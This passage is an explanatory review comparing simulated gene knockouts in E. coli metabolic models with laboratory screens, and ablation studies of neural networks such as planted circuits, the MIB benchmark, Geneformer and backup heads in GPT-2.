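Rushing and Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M, a small model, where zeroing a head in the last layer could raise the correct logit even on tokens where the head's direct effect was positive. For another head, on the tokens where it contributed most, S fell in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling. An unnatural replacement value can therefore make a useful component look unnecessary, as well as make a useless one look essential. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding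 zero ablation, or holding S at its original value while ablating, which removes the first term from the equation and leaves only the loss of the head's own contribution.

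## How well simulated gene knockouts match laboratory results

Biologists have checked thousands of simulated *E. coli* knockouts against real ones grown in the laboratory, and most of the predictions were correct. But the laboratory results also contain errors, and a predictor that identifies no essential genes can still be more than 80% accurate.

### How biologists test a gene in the laboratory

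The Keio collection is a library of *E. coli* strains, each with one gene deleted. In *A genome-scale metabolic flux model of Escherichia coli K–12*, Weaver, Keseler and colleagues (2014) compared their model with a Keio screen of 4,288 genes. That screen measured growth by optical density, or how cloudy the culture was.

Pooled transposon screens test many genes at once. A transposon is a piece of DNA that inserts itself into a genome and usually disables the gene it lands in. Researchers create a mixed population in which each mutant carries an insertion with its own DNA barcode, grow the mixture, and count the barcodes before and after. A gene's fitness score is the average log2 change in the abundance of its mutants. A score of 0 means the mutants' share of the population stayed the same, and a score of −2 means it fell to a quarter of its starting value.

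Either kind of screen can be wrong about a gene. A Keio strain can survive the loss of an essential gene if it carries a second copy of that gene, and Weaver and colleagues list two genes, folP and hemE, for which duplications hid the effect of the deletion. This is rare, as checks have found no partial duplications in 98.3% of the Keio strains, according to *Minicells as a Damage Disposal Mechanism in Escherichia coli*.

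Pooled mutants are harder to check because nobody examines them one by one. In *Model-driven analysis of mutant fitness experiments improves genome-scale metabolic models*, Ong, Courtney and colleagues (2020) checked 12 mutants from a pooled collection of *Zymomonas mobilis*, a bacterium that produces ethanol. Only five had the expected disruption. Five others had both a disrupted and an intact copy of the gene, and two had only the intact copy. These figures probably overstate the problem, because Ong and colleagues chose 11 of the 12 for screen results that were inconsistent or conflicted with their model, and because each *Z. mobilis* cell may carry more than 50 copies of its genome. Still, for 49 of the 429 genes with data, the results fell on opposite sides of the growth cut-off in two runs of the same experiment, so no model could match both runs on those genes.

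Mutants grown in a pool also have to compete with each other. In *Comparative analysis of gene importance in Escherichia coli across growth conditions*, Champie, Jeanneau and colleagues (2026) took pooled *E. coli* mutants through five successive 24-hour cultures in each of three media. They found that the nuo genes, which encode a large respiratory enzyme, were important for fitness in LB, a rich broth. Yet the Keio strains without these genes grow in LB on their own. When the researchers grew a nuoF deletion strain together with its parent, the parent quickly took over in LB but not in the other two media, and they don't know why. A simulated knockout has no competitors, so it is more like the Keio test.

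The medium can also contain nutrients that the experimenter did not intend to supply. The Keio screen on glucose used a buffer called MOPS, from which *E. coli* can extract sulfur. Weaver and colleagues point out that several genes for taking up sulfate are essential in a screen with a different buffer but not in the Keio screen.

### Why 93.5% is less impressive than it sounds

Edwards and Palsson published the first genome-scale model of *E. coli* in 2000. Its 2017 successor, iML1515, covers twice as many genes, according to *Current status and applications of genome-scale metabolic models*. The published accuracies for predicting essential genes are 91.4% for the 2007 model, 91.3% for the 2011 model, and 95.2% for the model that Weaver and colleagues built from a separate database. Merzbacher and colleagues report 93.5% for iML1515 on glucose.

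Most metabolic genes are dispensable on any one medium, so a predictor that uses no information about metabolism can also score well. In the data Weaver and colleagues used, 1,187 of the 1,445 genes in their model were dispensable on glucose. Predicting that every gene is dispensable would be correct for 82.1% of these genes but would identify no essential ones.

Weaver and colleagues also scored the same simulations against a stricter definition of "no growth". Under the loose definition, a gene is essential if the strain's optical density is at most 0.091 after 24 hours, which includes strains that grow slowly. The strict definition requires a density of at most 0.005 after both 24 and 48 hours, which means no visible growth.

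| | Loose definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly dispensable | 1,175 | 1,204 |
| Correctly essential | 200 | 134 |
| Falsely dispensable | 58 | 29 |
| Falsely essential | 12 | 78 |
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy of calling every gene dispensable | 82.1% | 88.7% |

Under the loose definition, the model is 13 percentage points more accurate than guessing that every gene is dispensable, but under the strict definition the advantage is only 4 points. The most common error also changes, from predicting that an essential gene is dispensable to predicting that a dispensable gene is essential, even though the model and the cells are the same.

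Two other measures, precision and recall, exclude genes correctly predicted to be dispensable. Precision is the share of genes predicted to be essential that actually are, and recall is the share of essential genes that the model identifies. Under the loose definition, precision is 200 out of 212, or 94%, and recall is 200 out of 258, or 78%. Under the strict definition, precision drops to 63% and recall rises to 82%. Guessing that every gene is dispensable gives a recall of zero under both definitions.

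A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible cut-off, so there is no need to choose just one. The area under the curve summarises the result in a single number. A perfect match gives an area of 1, and random guessing gives an area equal to the share of positive cases. Bernstein and colleagues used this area to score FBA. FBA predicts either growth or no growth, but fitness scores are graded, so they moved the cut-off along the fitness scores and measured how well low fitness identifies the cases where the model predicts no growth. This reverses the usual roles of prediction and test. A gene that is dispensable both in the model and in the laboratory still has little influence on the area.

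### Four *E. coli* models on 25 carbon sources

Bernstein and colleagues compared four successive models of *E. coli*, from 2003, 2007, 2011 and 2017, with pooled transposon screens on 25 carbon sources. They left out genes that the model needs even when every possible nutrient is available. Many of these had no reliable fitness scores anyway, because mutants lacking these genes are rare in the starting pool.

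With a fitness of −2 as the cut-off for growth, overall accuracy rose from 92.8% for the 2011 model to 93.8% for iML1515. But the area under the precision-recall curve fell steadily from the oldest model to the newest.

One reason for the disagreement is that newer models contain more genes. Adding a gene that does nothing in either the model or the cell raises overall accuracy by adding 25 correct predictions, one for each carbon source. Bernstein and colleagues calculated how each score would change if all the genes added in each update were like this. The area under the precision-recall curve changed less than the other measures, so they trusted it.

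Twenty years of work on the model seemed to have made it worse at finding essential genes. Bernstein and colleagues then examined iML1515's largest errors and found that many came from how they had simulated the experiment.

### Genes that looked essential because of missing vitamins

The clearest examples of genes that the model wrongly predicted to be essential were 21 genes for making vitamins and related compounds (biotin, pantothenate, thiamin, tetrahydrofolate and NAD+). The medium contained none of these compounds, so the model predicted that mutants unable to make them would not grow, but the mutants grew well in the pooled screens.

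A mutant could get a vitamin that it can't make and that the medium doesn't contain in two ways. In carry-over, the cell starts the experiment with a supply from its earlier growth and divides it among its descendants. In cross-feeding, the cell absorbs the vitamin, or something it can turn into the vitamin, from other mutants in the flask.

These explanations predict different things over time. Carried-over supplies halve with each generation, so after 12 generations a cell has about 1/4,096 of the original amount. Cross-feeding can continue as long as the neighbours keep growing. Bernstein and colleagues therefore looked at a separate experiment that measured fitness after 5 and 12 generations. Mutants in the pantothenate, thiamin and NAD+ pathways were only slightly impaired after 5 generations but severely impaired after 12, as carry-over predicts. Mutants in the biotin and tetrahydrofolate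 pathways were only slightly impaired at both times, which carry-over alone can't explain.

Bernstein and colleagues found further support for cross-feeding in *Gene Dispensability in Escherichia coli Grown in Thirty Different Carbon Environments*, which used Keio strains. Strains missing a gene for making biotin or tetrahydrofolate grew on solid medium, where colonies of different strains sit close together, but not in separate liquid cultures. Only two tetrahydrofolate genes showed this pattern, and both act early in the pathway, so the cells probably share a precursor, 4-aminobenzoate.

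Adding the five compounds to the simulated medium raised the scores of all four models and reversed the downward trend. The newer models had scored worse partly because their biomass reactions are more complete and include more of these vitamins, or products made from them. These models correctly predict that a cell without the genes to make the vitamins needs an outside supply. The mutants in the screen had such a supply, but the original simulations left it out.

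A modeller who doesn't know about cross-feeding could easily make the wrong correction. Matveishina and colleagues wrote algorithms that combine gene-protein-reaction rules from several models of *E. coli* and keep the combinations that best match the pooled data. They applied the algorithms to a version of iML1515 that already included corrections by Bernstein and colleagues. By adding isoenzymes to the rules, the algorithms corrected the predictions for three genes that the model had wrongly classed as essential. One of these genes encodes dethiobiotin synthase, an enzyme in the biotin pathway. The proposed isoenzyme may well exist, since laboratory tests support the same function for the added gene, b1593. But if it were enough for growth, the biotin mutants should also have grown in separate liquid cultures. Cross-feeding fits both results better. The new rule improves the match with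 the pooled screen, but it may do so by giving the model an alternative enzyme that an isolated cell can't depend on.

### Backups that exist only in the model

When a model falsely predicts that a gene is essential, the error must be in the medium, the biomass reaction, the list of reactions or the gene rules. FBA's assumption that a cell grows as fast as it can doesn't cause this error, because a maximum growth rate of zero means that no flux pattern the model allows would let the cell grow. The assumption can also lead a model to falsely predict that a gene is dispensable, since the solver may rely on a flux pattern that the real cell never uses.

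Isoenzymes are a common example of why simulated and laboratory knockouts disagree. Bernstein and colleagues identified eight genes that the cell badly needs but that the model can replace through an OR rule. One is the leucine-synthesis gene leuB, which the model replaces with dmlA. The dmlA enzyme can catalyse the reaction, but the cell makes over 50 times as much of it when D-malate is present as it does on glucose. Without D-malate, dmlA is unlikely to rescue a cell that has lost leuB, but under the OR rule it is always available.

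Other backups fail for different reasons. This table combines cases from Bernstein and colleagues and from Weaver and colleagues:

| Deleted gene | Backup in the model | Likely reason it fails in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| leuB | dmlA | the cell makes little of it without D-malate |
| ilvA | tdcB | the cell makes it only without oxygen |
| gltA | prpC | the cell makes it only when propionate is present |
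| metE | metH | the enzyme needs vitamin B12, which may be missing |
| aroE | ydiB | the enzyme is less efficient and may run in the opposite direction |
| thrA | metL and lysC | the products of their own pathways inhibit these enzymes |

A modeller could easily miss why losing thrA matters. *E. coli* has three enzymes for the same step, each of which helps supply different amino acids and is inhibited when those amino acids are plentiful. Without thrA, the cell still has enough of the amino acids that the other two enzymes help supply, so those enzymes stay inhibited and don't make up for the loss.

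Some cases remain unexplained. The supposed backup for aroK, aroL, is reportedly about 100 times as active as the enzyme it would replace, so it should be able to compensate for the loss of aroK. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that some genes of this kind have a second essential function that the model lacks, such as removing a toxic compound.

A backup gene can also support some growth but not normal growth. In the COBRApy example, pfkB fully replaced pfkA. Weaver and colleagues report that the real pfkA deletion strain reached an optical density of only 0.087 after 24 hours, because the pfkB enzyme is not active enough to support strong growth. That is just below the loose cut-off of 0.091, so pfkA counts as falsely dispensable under the loose definition, but the same prediction is correct under the strict one. This helps to explain why the number of falsely dispensable genes falls from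 58 to 29 under the strict definition.

A model can wrongly predict that cells will grow without a gene because it allows a detour around the missing reaction. The cell needs serA, serB and serC to make the amino acid serine, but the model iML1515 predicts growth without them because it can run another reaction backwards, from glycine to serine. Bernstein and colleagues corrected all three predictions by making that reaction one-way. They note that some researchers have proposed the reverse reaction as a real route, though the evidence for it is not firm. Weaver and colleagues found the same kind of error for serA in their own model, but attributed it to two enzymes earlier in the detour, on the route from threonine to glycine. The cell makes these enzymes in response to leucine, which the medium did not contain. Making the reaction one-way or removing the two enzymes from the model would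 block the detour, so a correct prediction doesn't show which explanation is right.

Bernstein and colleagues traced other errors to hydrogen ions, which the model lets cross the cell membrane without accounting for differences in concentration. Fixing the net flow of hydrogen ions at a small outward value made the four genes for succinate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in energy metabolism, essential for growth on acetate in the model, as they are in the screen. Larger values made the predictions much worse.

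### What the corrections prove

iML1515 matched the screens much better after the vitamins were added, the serine reaction was made one-way and the eight isoenzyme rules were changed. Its area under the precision-recall curve was apparently 0.843. The paper prints 8.43, but this area cannot exceed 1, and the paper compares it with 0.844. Matveishina and colleagues used 15 of the carbon sources and calculated areas of 0.593 for the standard iML1515 and 0.754 for the adjusted version.

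Some of this improvement was guaranteed, because Bernstein and colleagues chose the eight isoenzyme genes that the model had mispredicted, changed those genes' rules, and then scored the model on the same data. When the model mispredicts a gene, it usually does so on all 25 carbon sources, so correcting a few genes changes the area a lot. The vitamin correction has better support, because the evidence from 5 and 12 generations came from a separate experiment.

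The isoenzyme explanation also has some independent support. *Structural systems pharmacology* used a version of iML1515 that keeps only the dominant isoenzyme for each reaction, the one the cell produces most of on glucose. It describes this version as more accurate for gene knockouts. The choice of isoenzymes was based on expression data and did not depend on which knockout predictions were wrong. When Bernstein and colleagues left every gene with an OR rule out of the comparison, whether or not the model had predicted it correctly, the scores of all four models rose.

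Matveishina and colleagues tested their corrections more fairly by choosing new gene rules using growth on carbon sources and then checking them on 13 nitrogen sources, where the improvements largely held up. Because the mutants were the same, this shows that the rules work on new media but not that they work for new genes. The study also found that a semi-automatically built model from a public collection scored 0.642, higher than the standard iML1515, which has had years of manual work, so more manual work doesn't always lead to better knockout predictions.

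### Predictors that learn from real knockouts

Another approach is to train a predictor on laboratory results. In *Machine learning based analyses on metabolic networks supports high-throughput knockout screens*, Plaimas, Mallm and colleagues (2008) did this with a classifier that used several kinds of information about each enzyme, including its place in the network and the results of FBA.

Merzbacher and colleagues developed a more recent method called Flux Cone Learning. The flux cone is the set of all flux patterns that a metabolic model allows. Deleting a gene can remove some of these patterns. The method works as follows:

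1. Delete a gene from the model and draw 100 random flux patterns from those that remain.
2. Label all 100 patterns with the laboratory result for that gene, essential or dispensable.
3. Repeat this for many genes, and train a classifier to predict the label from the fluxes.
4. For a gene the classifier hasn't seen, draw 100 patterns in the same way and average the classifier's predictions.

Merzbacher and colleagues removed the biomass reaction from the training data so the classifier couldn't learn that low growth means essential. The procedure doesn't assume that the cell maximises growth. They trained the classifier on 1,202 *E. coli* genes, 80% of the total, and tested it on the other 300. Its average accuracy was 95%, compared with 93.5% for FBA, a difference of about five genes in the test set. Most of the gain was on essential genes, where accuracy improved by 6%, compared with 1%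 on dispensable genes.

The random split may make the test easier than it looks. If two genes encode subunits of one enzyme and the subunits have no other role, deleting either gene blocks the same reaction and leaves the same flux cone. A classifier trained on one of these genes has in effect been trained on the other. Holding out whole enzymes or pathways would be a harder test. Bernstein and colleagues did something closer to this when they trained a classifier to recognise iML1515's falsely dispensable genes from simulated fluxes. They tested it on genes and carbon sources that were both absent from the training data, and it did only slightly better than chance.

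Results for more complex organisms are weaker. In yeast, the accuracy of Flux Cone Learning ranged from 87.5% to 90.3% across training runs. The held-out test set had 192 dispensable and 31 essential genes, so predicting that every gene is dispensable would be 86.1% accurate. In Chinese hamster ovary cells, which drug companies use to produce proteins, the method did only slightly better than FBA. Merzbacher and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete metabolic model.

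FBA itself predicts essential genes badly in mammalian cells, but its accuracy score doesn't show this. Sharma, Marucci and Abdallah (2026), in *Flux sampling and graph neural networks for improved gene essentiality prediction*, compared FBA with FluxGAT, a neural network that treats the metabolic model as a graph. Each reaction is a node, and two reactions are linked if one makes a compound the other uses. FluxGAT learns from random flux patterns of the intact cell, so it doesn't need a separate set of samples for every deletion.

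| | Essential genes found | Dispensable genes correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Hamster cells, FBA | 30.4% | 98.5% |
| Hamster cells, FluxGAT | 57.6% | 97.7% |
| Mouse, FBA | 1.7% | 99.6% |
| Mouse, FluxGAT | 27.2% | 80.1% |

In the hamster cells, FluxGAT found nearly twice as many essential genes as FBA, with little downside. The mouse results are much less encouraging. The reported rates imply that about 300 of the 547 mouse genes in the comparison counted as essential, and that FBA found about five of them and FluxGAT about 80. FluxGAT's overall accuracy works out at only about 51%, while calling every gene essential would have scored about 55%. The mouse labels are also rough, because Sharma and colleagues counted a gene as essential even if it was essential in only some of the conditions tested.

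FluxGAT has a similar problem to the random-split one, because Sharma and colleagues divided the training and test data by reaction. One gene can be responsible for several reactions, so the same gene can appear in both sets. When they removed the sizes of the flows from the graph and kept only the links, the predictions became only modestly worse. FluxGAT therefore learns mostly from which reactions are active and how they connect, and fairly little from how much material flows between them.

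### Trained predictors and simulations answer different questions

A trained predictor can combine a metabolic model with laboratory results for some genes to predict the results for others. It can correct for backups that exist only in the model, because the training data may show that a gene is essential even when the model has a way around it. It can just as easily learn errors in the laboratory screen. If mutants that can't make biotin survive in a pool by cross-feeding, a predictor trained on that pool will learn that biotin genes are dispensable, and it will still score well on other genes from the same pool.

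FBA needs no knockout results, so biologists can use it on an organism that nobody has screened. But the accuracies reported for well-known models partly reflect adjustments made using knockout results. Weaver and colleagues reached 95.2% after investigating wrong predictions and correcting their database. The "core" biomass reaction they used came from earlier modellers, who had chosen its ingredients partly to match laboratory results on essential genes. *Iterative reconstruction of a global metabolic model of Acinetobacter baylyi ADP1* (Durot, Le Fèvre and colleagues, 2008) reports accuracy before and after such corrections for a soil bacterium. The first model got 1,262 of 1,412 growth predictions right, or 89%. After 65 corrections based on the same experiments, about 94% were right. The 89% figure is the better guide to how a new model would do on an organism without knockout data.

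A biologist can also trace each prediction to a cause in the model and test that explanation. The first version of the *Z. mobilis* model wrongly predicted that the bacterium needs fumarase, an enzyme that consumes fumarate. Ong and colleagues traced the error to the steady-state rule. Reactions that the cell needs for growth produce fumarate, and without fumarase the model had no way to remove it, so the solver found no solution. They guessed that the real mutant releases fumarate into the medium, and measurements confirmed this. Adding that release to the model corrected the predictions for fumarase and for malic enzyme, whose gene had looked essential for the same reason.

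## How well neural ablation finds parts already known to matter

Neural network ablation has no equivalent to testing a simulated gene knockout in the laboratory, but researchers have found three partial substitutes. They have built networks whose working parts they know in advance, tested predictions about single ablations by ablating many components at once, and studied networks trained on cell data, where they can check results against independent biological facts.

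### Planting a mechanism in a network

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool of the same name that compiles a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer knows which component carries out each step, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds the right components. But compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero. According to the paper, nobody will probably ever compile a full language model this way.

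Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to work in the same way as compiled ones. Their collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. The tasks are small, such as reporting what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", or recognising spam from keywords. The training works as follows:

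1. Compile a program, and create an untrained network with some extra attention heads. Assign each step of the program to a component of the new network, and leave the other components idle.
2. Run both networks on one input, but replace the output of the component responsible for one step with its value from another input. Penalise the new network if its answer differs from the compiled network's.
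3. Make the same kind of swap in an idle component, and penalise the new network if its answer is no longer correct.
4. Penalise wrong answers in ordinary runs.

For the 16 main networks, training continued until every swap on held-out inputs gave the intended result. An older version of the method left out step 3. Its networks gave correct answers and their planted components worked, but the supposedly idle components also affected the output.

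### Ablating the planted parts

Training used the swaps in steps 2 and 3, which are resample ablations, so resample ablation is almost guaranteed to separate planted components from idle ones. Mean and zero ablation are fairer tests because training didn't use them. The table shows how often ablating one component changed the output in three of the networks, with the median for planted components and the highest value for idle ones.

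| Task | Component | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" tokens | planted | 100% | 76% | 84% |
| | idle | 9% | 9% | 43% |
| Share of "open" tokens minus share of "close" tokens | planted | 86% | 67% | 93% |
| | idle | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Spam detection | planted | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| | idle | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Mean ablation separates the two groups in all three networks. Zero ablation wrongly makes idle components look essential in the first two networks and the planted component of the spam detector look dispensable.

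Step 3 helps explain why some components falsely appear essential. It penalises an idle component only if swapping its output makes the answer wrong, so the component can still supply a constant, which zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the idle components with large zero-ablation effects had outputs that barely varied. They also acknowledge that the planted circuits may not describe the networks entirely accurately.

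In one network, which repeats tokens in a growing pattern, mean-ablating any single idle component changed nothing, but mean-ablating all of them together cut accuracy to 64%. So many unusual values at once may have disrupted the network, or the idle components may have been backing each other up. Training had swapped only one idle component at a time, so it did not penalise such backups. For the 69 networks they added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped about half of the idle components at once to discourage backups.

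### Which search methods recover the circuit

Gupta and colleagues also tested five automatic methods for finding circuits on the 16 main networks. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random connection from the planted circuit above a random connection from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

ACDC, which ablates connections and drops those that matter little, did best overall. Its score on a randomly chosen network was higher than a randomly chosen score from plain attribution patching about 91% of the time. The figure was about 74% when ACDC was compared with a method that learns which components to keep. ACDC had no significant advantage over a version of attribution patching that averages slopes over several points.

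Plain attribution patching probably did badly because the slopes in these networks were very small. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training the networks to perfection made the slopes this small. Averaging the slopes helps here, as it did in the earlier example with M = 1 − (1 − a)².

### From planted circuits to ordinary networks

The planted networks resemble ordinarily trained networks more than compiled networks do. Gupta and colleagues took the circuits that ACDC found at different cut-offs, ablated everything else, and compared the resulting accuracies with those of ordinarily trained networks. The correlation was 0.80 for the planted networks and 0.57 for the compiled ones. ACDC found the circuit more easily in most of the compiled networks, which suggests that circuits are harder to find in more realistic networks.

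The same team tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 Mary-and-John sentences. Resampling a component inside the published circuit changed the answer in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. Some outside components had larger effects than some inside ones. These figures exclude the first MLP block, which was not part of the original study. Resampling that block changed the answer 99.9% of the time. In the planted version of the task, the median effect of resampling a circuit component was 99%.

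The comparison exaggerates the difference, because each step of the planted circuit had a whole layer to itself. Still, GPT-2 seems to spread the work over more components or to have more backups, as Gupta and colleagues suggest. Their training method discourages both, so we can learn little from the planted networks about how often backups hide a needed component in an ordinary network. The planted networks are more useful for exposing bad methods. A method that can't find the only circuit in a tiny network is unlikely to find one in a language model that does thousands of things, but a method that succeeds on the tiny network may still fail on the language model.

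### Testing predicted effects with real ablations

Testing attribution patching against real ablations is the closest match to testing simulated knockouts in the laboratory. *MIB* tests it and several other methods this way on ordinary language models. Each method ranks the connections between components by importance. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, ablates all the others, and calculates how much of the behaviour is left:

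f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(N) is the logit difference in the full network, m(C) with only the circuit C intact, and m(∅) with everything ablated. If these are 3.5, 2.9 and 0.5, f is 0.8. The benchmark's circuit–model distance is the average gap between f and 1 across all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. A method whose circuits do nothing until every connection is restored scores about 0.75, and random rankings score about the same.

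*MIB* also trained a network with a planted Mary-and-John circuit and used AUROC to score the methods on it. The table shows results for the methods that rank connections, on the tasks where it was computationally feasible to ablate every connection separately. Qwen is a language model with half a billion parameters.

| Ranking method | Planted network, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, names (lower is better) | Qwen, names (lower is better) | Qwen, multiple choice (lower is better) |
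|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Ablating each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Slopes averaged along a change of input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Slopes averaged along a change of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The faster predictions work about as well as the ablations they are meant to approximate in GPT-2, and much better in Qwen and the planted network. *MIB* suggests that ablating each connection may have done badly because it was so slow that *MIB* ran it on fewer prompts. It also points out that the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of ablating many connections together.

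When two components back each other up, a poor estimate of single ablations can be a better guide to joint ones. Suppose M = min(1, a + b), and a and b are both 1 in the intact network. Setting either to 0 leaves M at 1, so single ablation gives both an importance of zero. If the input instead changes gradually, so that a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the slope of M with respect to a is 1 for the first half of the change and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5. The same is true of b, so the two importances add up to 1, which is the loss from removing both. This may partly explain why averaged slopes did well, though *MIB* doesn't test it. It can't explain the success of plain attribution patching, which would give both components zero here.

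The planted network's result is harder to explain. Too few prompts would make a ranking noisier and pull its AUROC towards 0.5, not down to 0.28. Random rankings scored only 0.44, so chance may have a large effect on results from this one small network. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC, which also performs real ablations, did well on 16 planted networks. But ACDC leaves each dropped connection ablated while it tests the next. In the example with two backups, it would drop a without harming performance and then have to keep b. The resulting circuit would be sufficient but would leave out a.

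The choice of replacement value also gave some methods an advantage. On GPT-2, attribution patching scored 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants (lower is better). *MIB* describes this as expected, because it also used counterfactual values to test the circuits. On the planted network, where results were judged against the known wiring, means and optimal constants did slightly better than counterfactual values.

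A good circuit–model distance shows that the chosen connections can reproduce the behaviour when everything else is ablated, but not that they include every connection the network uses. *MIB* acknowledges that whether they include every connection can't practically be measured without knowing the true circuit. Nobody can therefore count the parts of an ordinary language model that are wrongly judged dispensable, as biologists can with genes.

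Later entries to the benchmark improved on these methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Finding a component does not show what it does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends the planted networks into a benchmark for explaining circuits as well as locating them.

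### Networks trained on data about cells

Some transformers learn from gene activity instead of text. Geneformer reads a cell as a list of its genes, ordered by activity, and learns to fill in hidden genes. Researchers have used its attention weights to guess which genes regulate which others. They can check these guesses against experiments on cells, which researchers studying language models can't do.

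*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested a version of Geneformer with 324 attention heads, 18 in each of 18 layers. It ranked the heads by how well their attention identified gene pairs in TRRUST, a database of known regulatory relationships. It then zeroed groups of heads and measured how well the network's attention predicted the results of laboratory experiments.

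In each of these 280 experiments, biologists reduced the activity of one gene and recorded which other genes changed. The score is the AUROC for using attention to identify the genes that changed, averaged over the experiments. The intact network scored 0.704, and the table shows how much the score fell after ablation.

| Heads removed | Loss, top-ranked heads | Loss, random heads |
|---|---|---|
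| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Removing the top-ranked heads never caused a significant loss, while removing 10 or 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones and that the network spreads the relevant computation widely.

The evidence for this comparison is weak. The largest loss, 0.0071, is only about 3.5% of the network's advantage over guessing. When 50 heads were removed, the order reversed, and the random heads mattered less than the top-ranked ones. Three other random sets gave losses between 0.0004 and 0.0028, so the result depends heavily on which random heads were chosen.

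A separate analysis of scGPT, another single-cell network, better supports the idea that components work together. Kendiukhov compared the total effect of an intervention with the sum of the effects measured one component at a time. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the two differed by more than sampling error could explain.

### Checking that an ablation took effect

If removing a head doesn't change the score, the network may not need the head, or the ablation may not have done anything, for example because the head's output was already close to zero. Biologists face this problem too, as with the *Z. mobilis* mutants that still had an intact copy of the gene that was supposed to be disrupted.

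Kendiukhov therefore compared the altered network's internal activations and logits with the intact network's for six interventions. Three made selected heads attend equally to every gene, and three zeroed MLP blocks. All six changed the activations, with maximum cosine distances (a measure of how far a vector's direction has turned) between 0.023 and 0.190. The check did not cover the head removals in the table, so it supports those results only indirectly.

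Removing a part can change a score only if the effect reaches the point where the score is measured. Zeroing the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15 caused the largest internal change of the six, yet the score stayed the same to four decimal places. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 didn't change it either. The intact score of 0.704 is also the score for attention in layer 13, the layer Kendiukhov had chosen in advance for the main analysis. If the ablation scores also came from that layer, nothing removed after its attention step could have changed them. This would explain the unchanged scores, and perhaps much of the result for the top-ranked heads, since attention in the later layers tends to agree best with TRRUST.

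An experimenter can guard against this by also removing something that should matter and checking that the score falls. Zeroing the MLP block in layer 8 lowered the score by 0.0053, which shows that the measurement can respond to some ablations, but not that it could respond to ablations in later layers. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive test of whether its methods would detect real regulatory knowledge if the network had it.

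### What the network uses and what is true of the cell

TRRUST and the laboratory experiments describe cells, so they can show whether a head's attention matches real biology, but not whether Geneformer uses that head. A head could match the biology perfectly without affecting a network's output, and a head that has learned something false could still affect it.

Kendiukhov gives strong evidence that attention adds little information about the cell beyond what simpler statistics provide. The variation in a gene's activity between cells predicts the experimental results with an AUROC of 0.881, without any neural network. A predictor using three simple statistics for each gene reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. A biologist therefore has little reason to use attention weights for this prediction, whatever Geneformer itself does with them.

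To find out what Geneformer uses, a researcher has to measure how an ablation changes the network's output, which is its prediction of hidden genes. In Kendiukhov's check on the interventions, making the ten top-ranked heads attend equally to every gene changed the output logits 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads. By this measure, the heads that match known biology matter more to the network than random ones, but a comparison with a single random set is weak evidence.

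## How other components mask the loss of an ablated one

Ablating a component often does less damage than expected from its normal contribution, because later components change their outputs in response. Researchers call this self-repair, and it happens within a single forward pass, without retraining.

Self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, can make a needed component look unnecessary. Researchers have measured it in several language models since 2022, but they disagree about its cause. One explanation is that dormant backups become active when the main component is removed. The other is that some components always counteract the main one, so removing it also removes their opposing effect.

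### Backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in GPT-2 small while studying the Mary-and-John task, which they call indirect object identification. A simple procedure for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is to list the names (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one left.

In rough outline, some heads in the circuit detect that "John" has appeared before. Four later heads carry this information to the final position, where it steers three "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head, both counted from zero.

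Wang and colleagues found the name movers with a technique called path patching. They replaced each head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach the final logits only by routes that bypass the other attention heads, so those heads' outputs did not change in response. They also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, which they call negative name movers.

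Ablating all three known name movers at once, to check that none had been missed, reduced the logit difference by only 5%, which would take it from 3.56 to about 3.4. On this evidence alone, the heads that write the answer would all count as dispensable.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching in the ablated network, they found other heads writing "Mary" to the output. They called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers. In the intact network, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

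Backups also make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. With all other heads ablated, the 26-head circuit produces 87% of the full network's logit difference. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads comes closer, within 0.1 of the full network's 3.56. To find what such a circuit leaves out, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both it and the full network and compared the results. Without the name movers, the smaller circuit does much worse than the full network, which still has its backups.

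The 26-head circuit passed this test when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the circuit and the full network differ by up to 3.09. The network apparently has other ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

### Compensation without dropout

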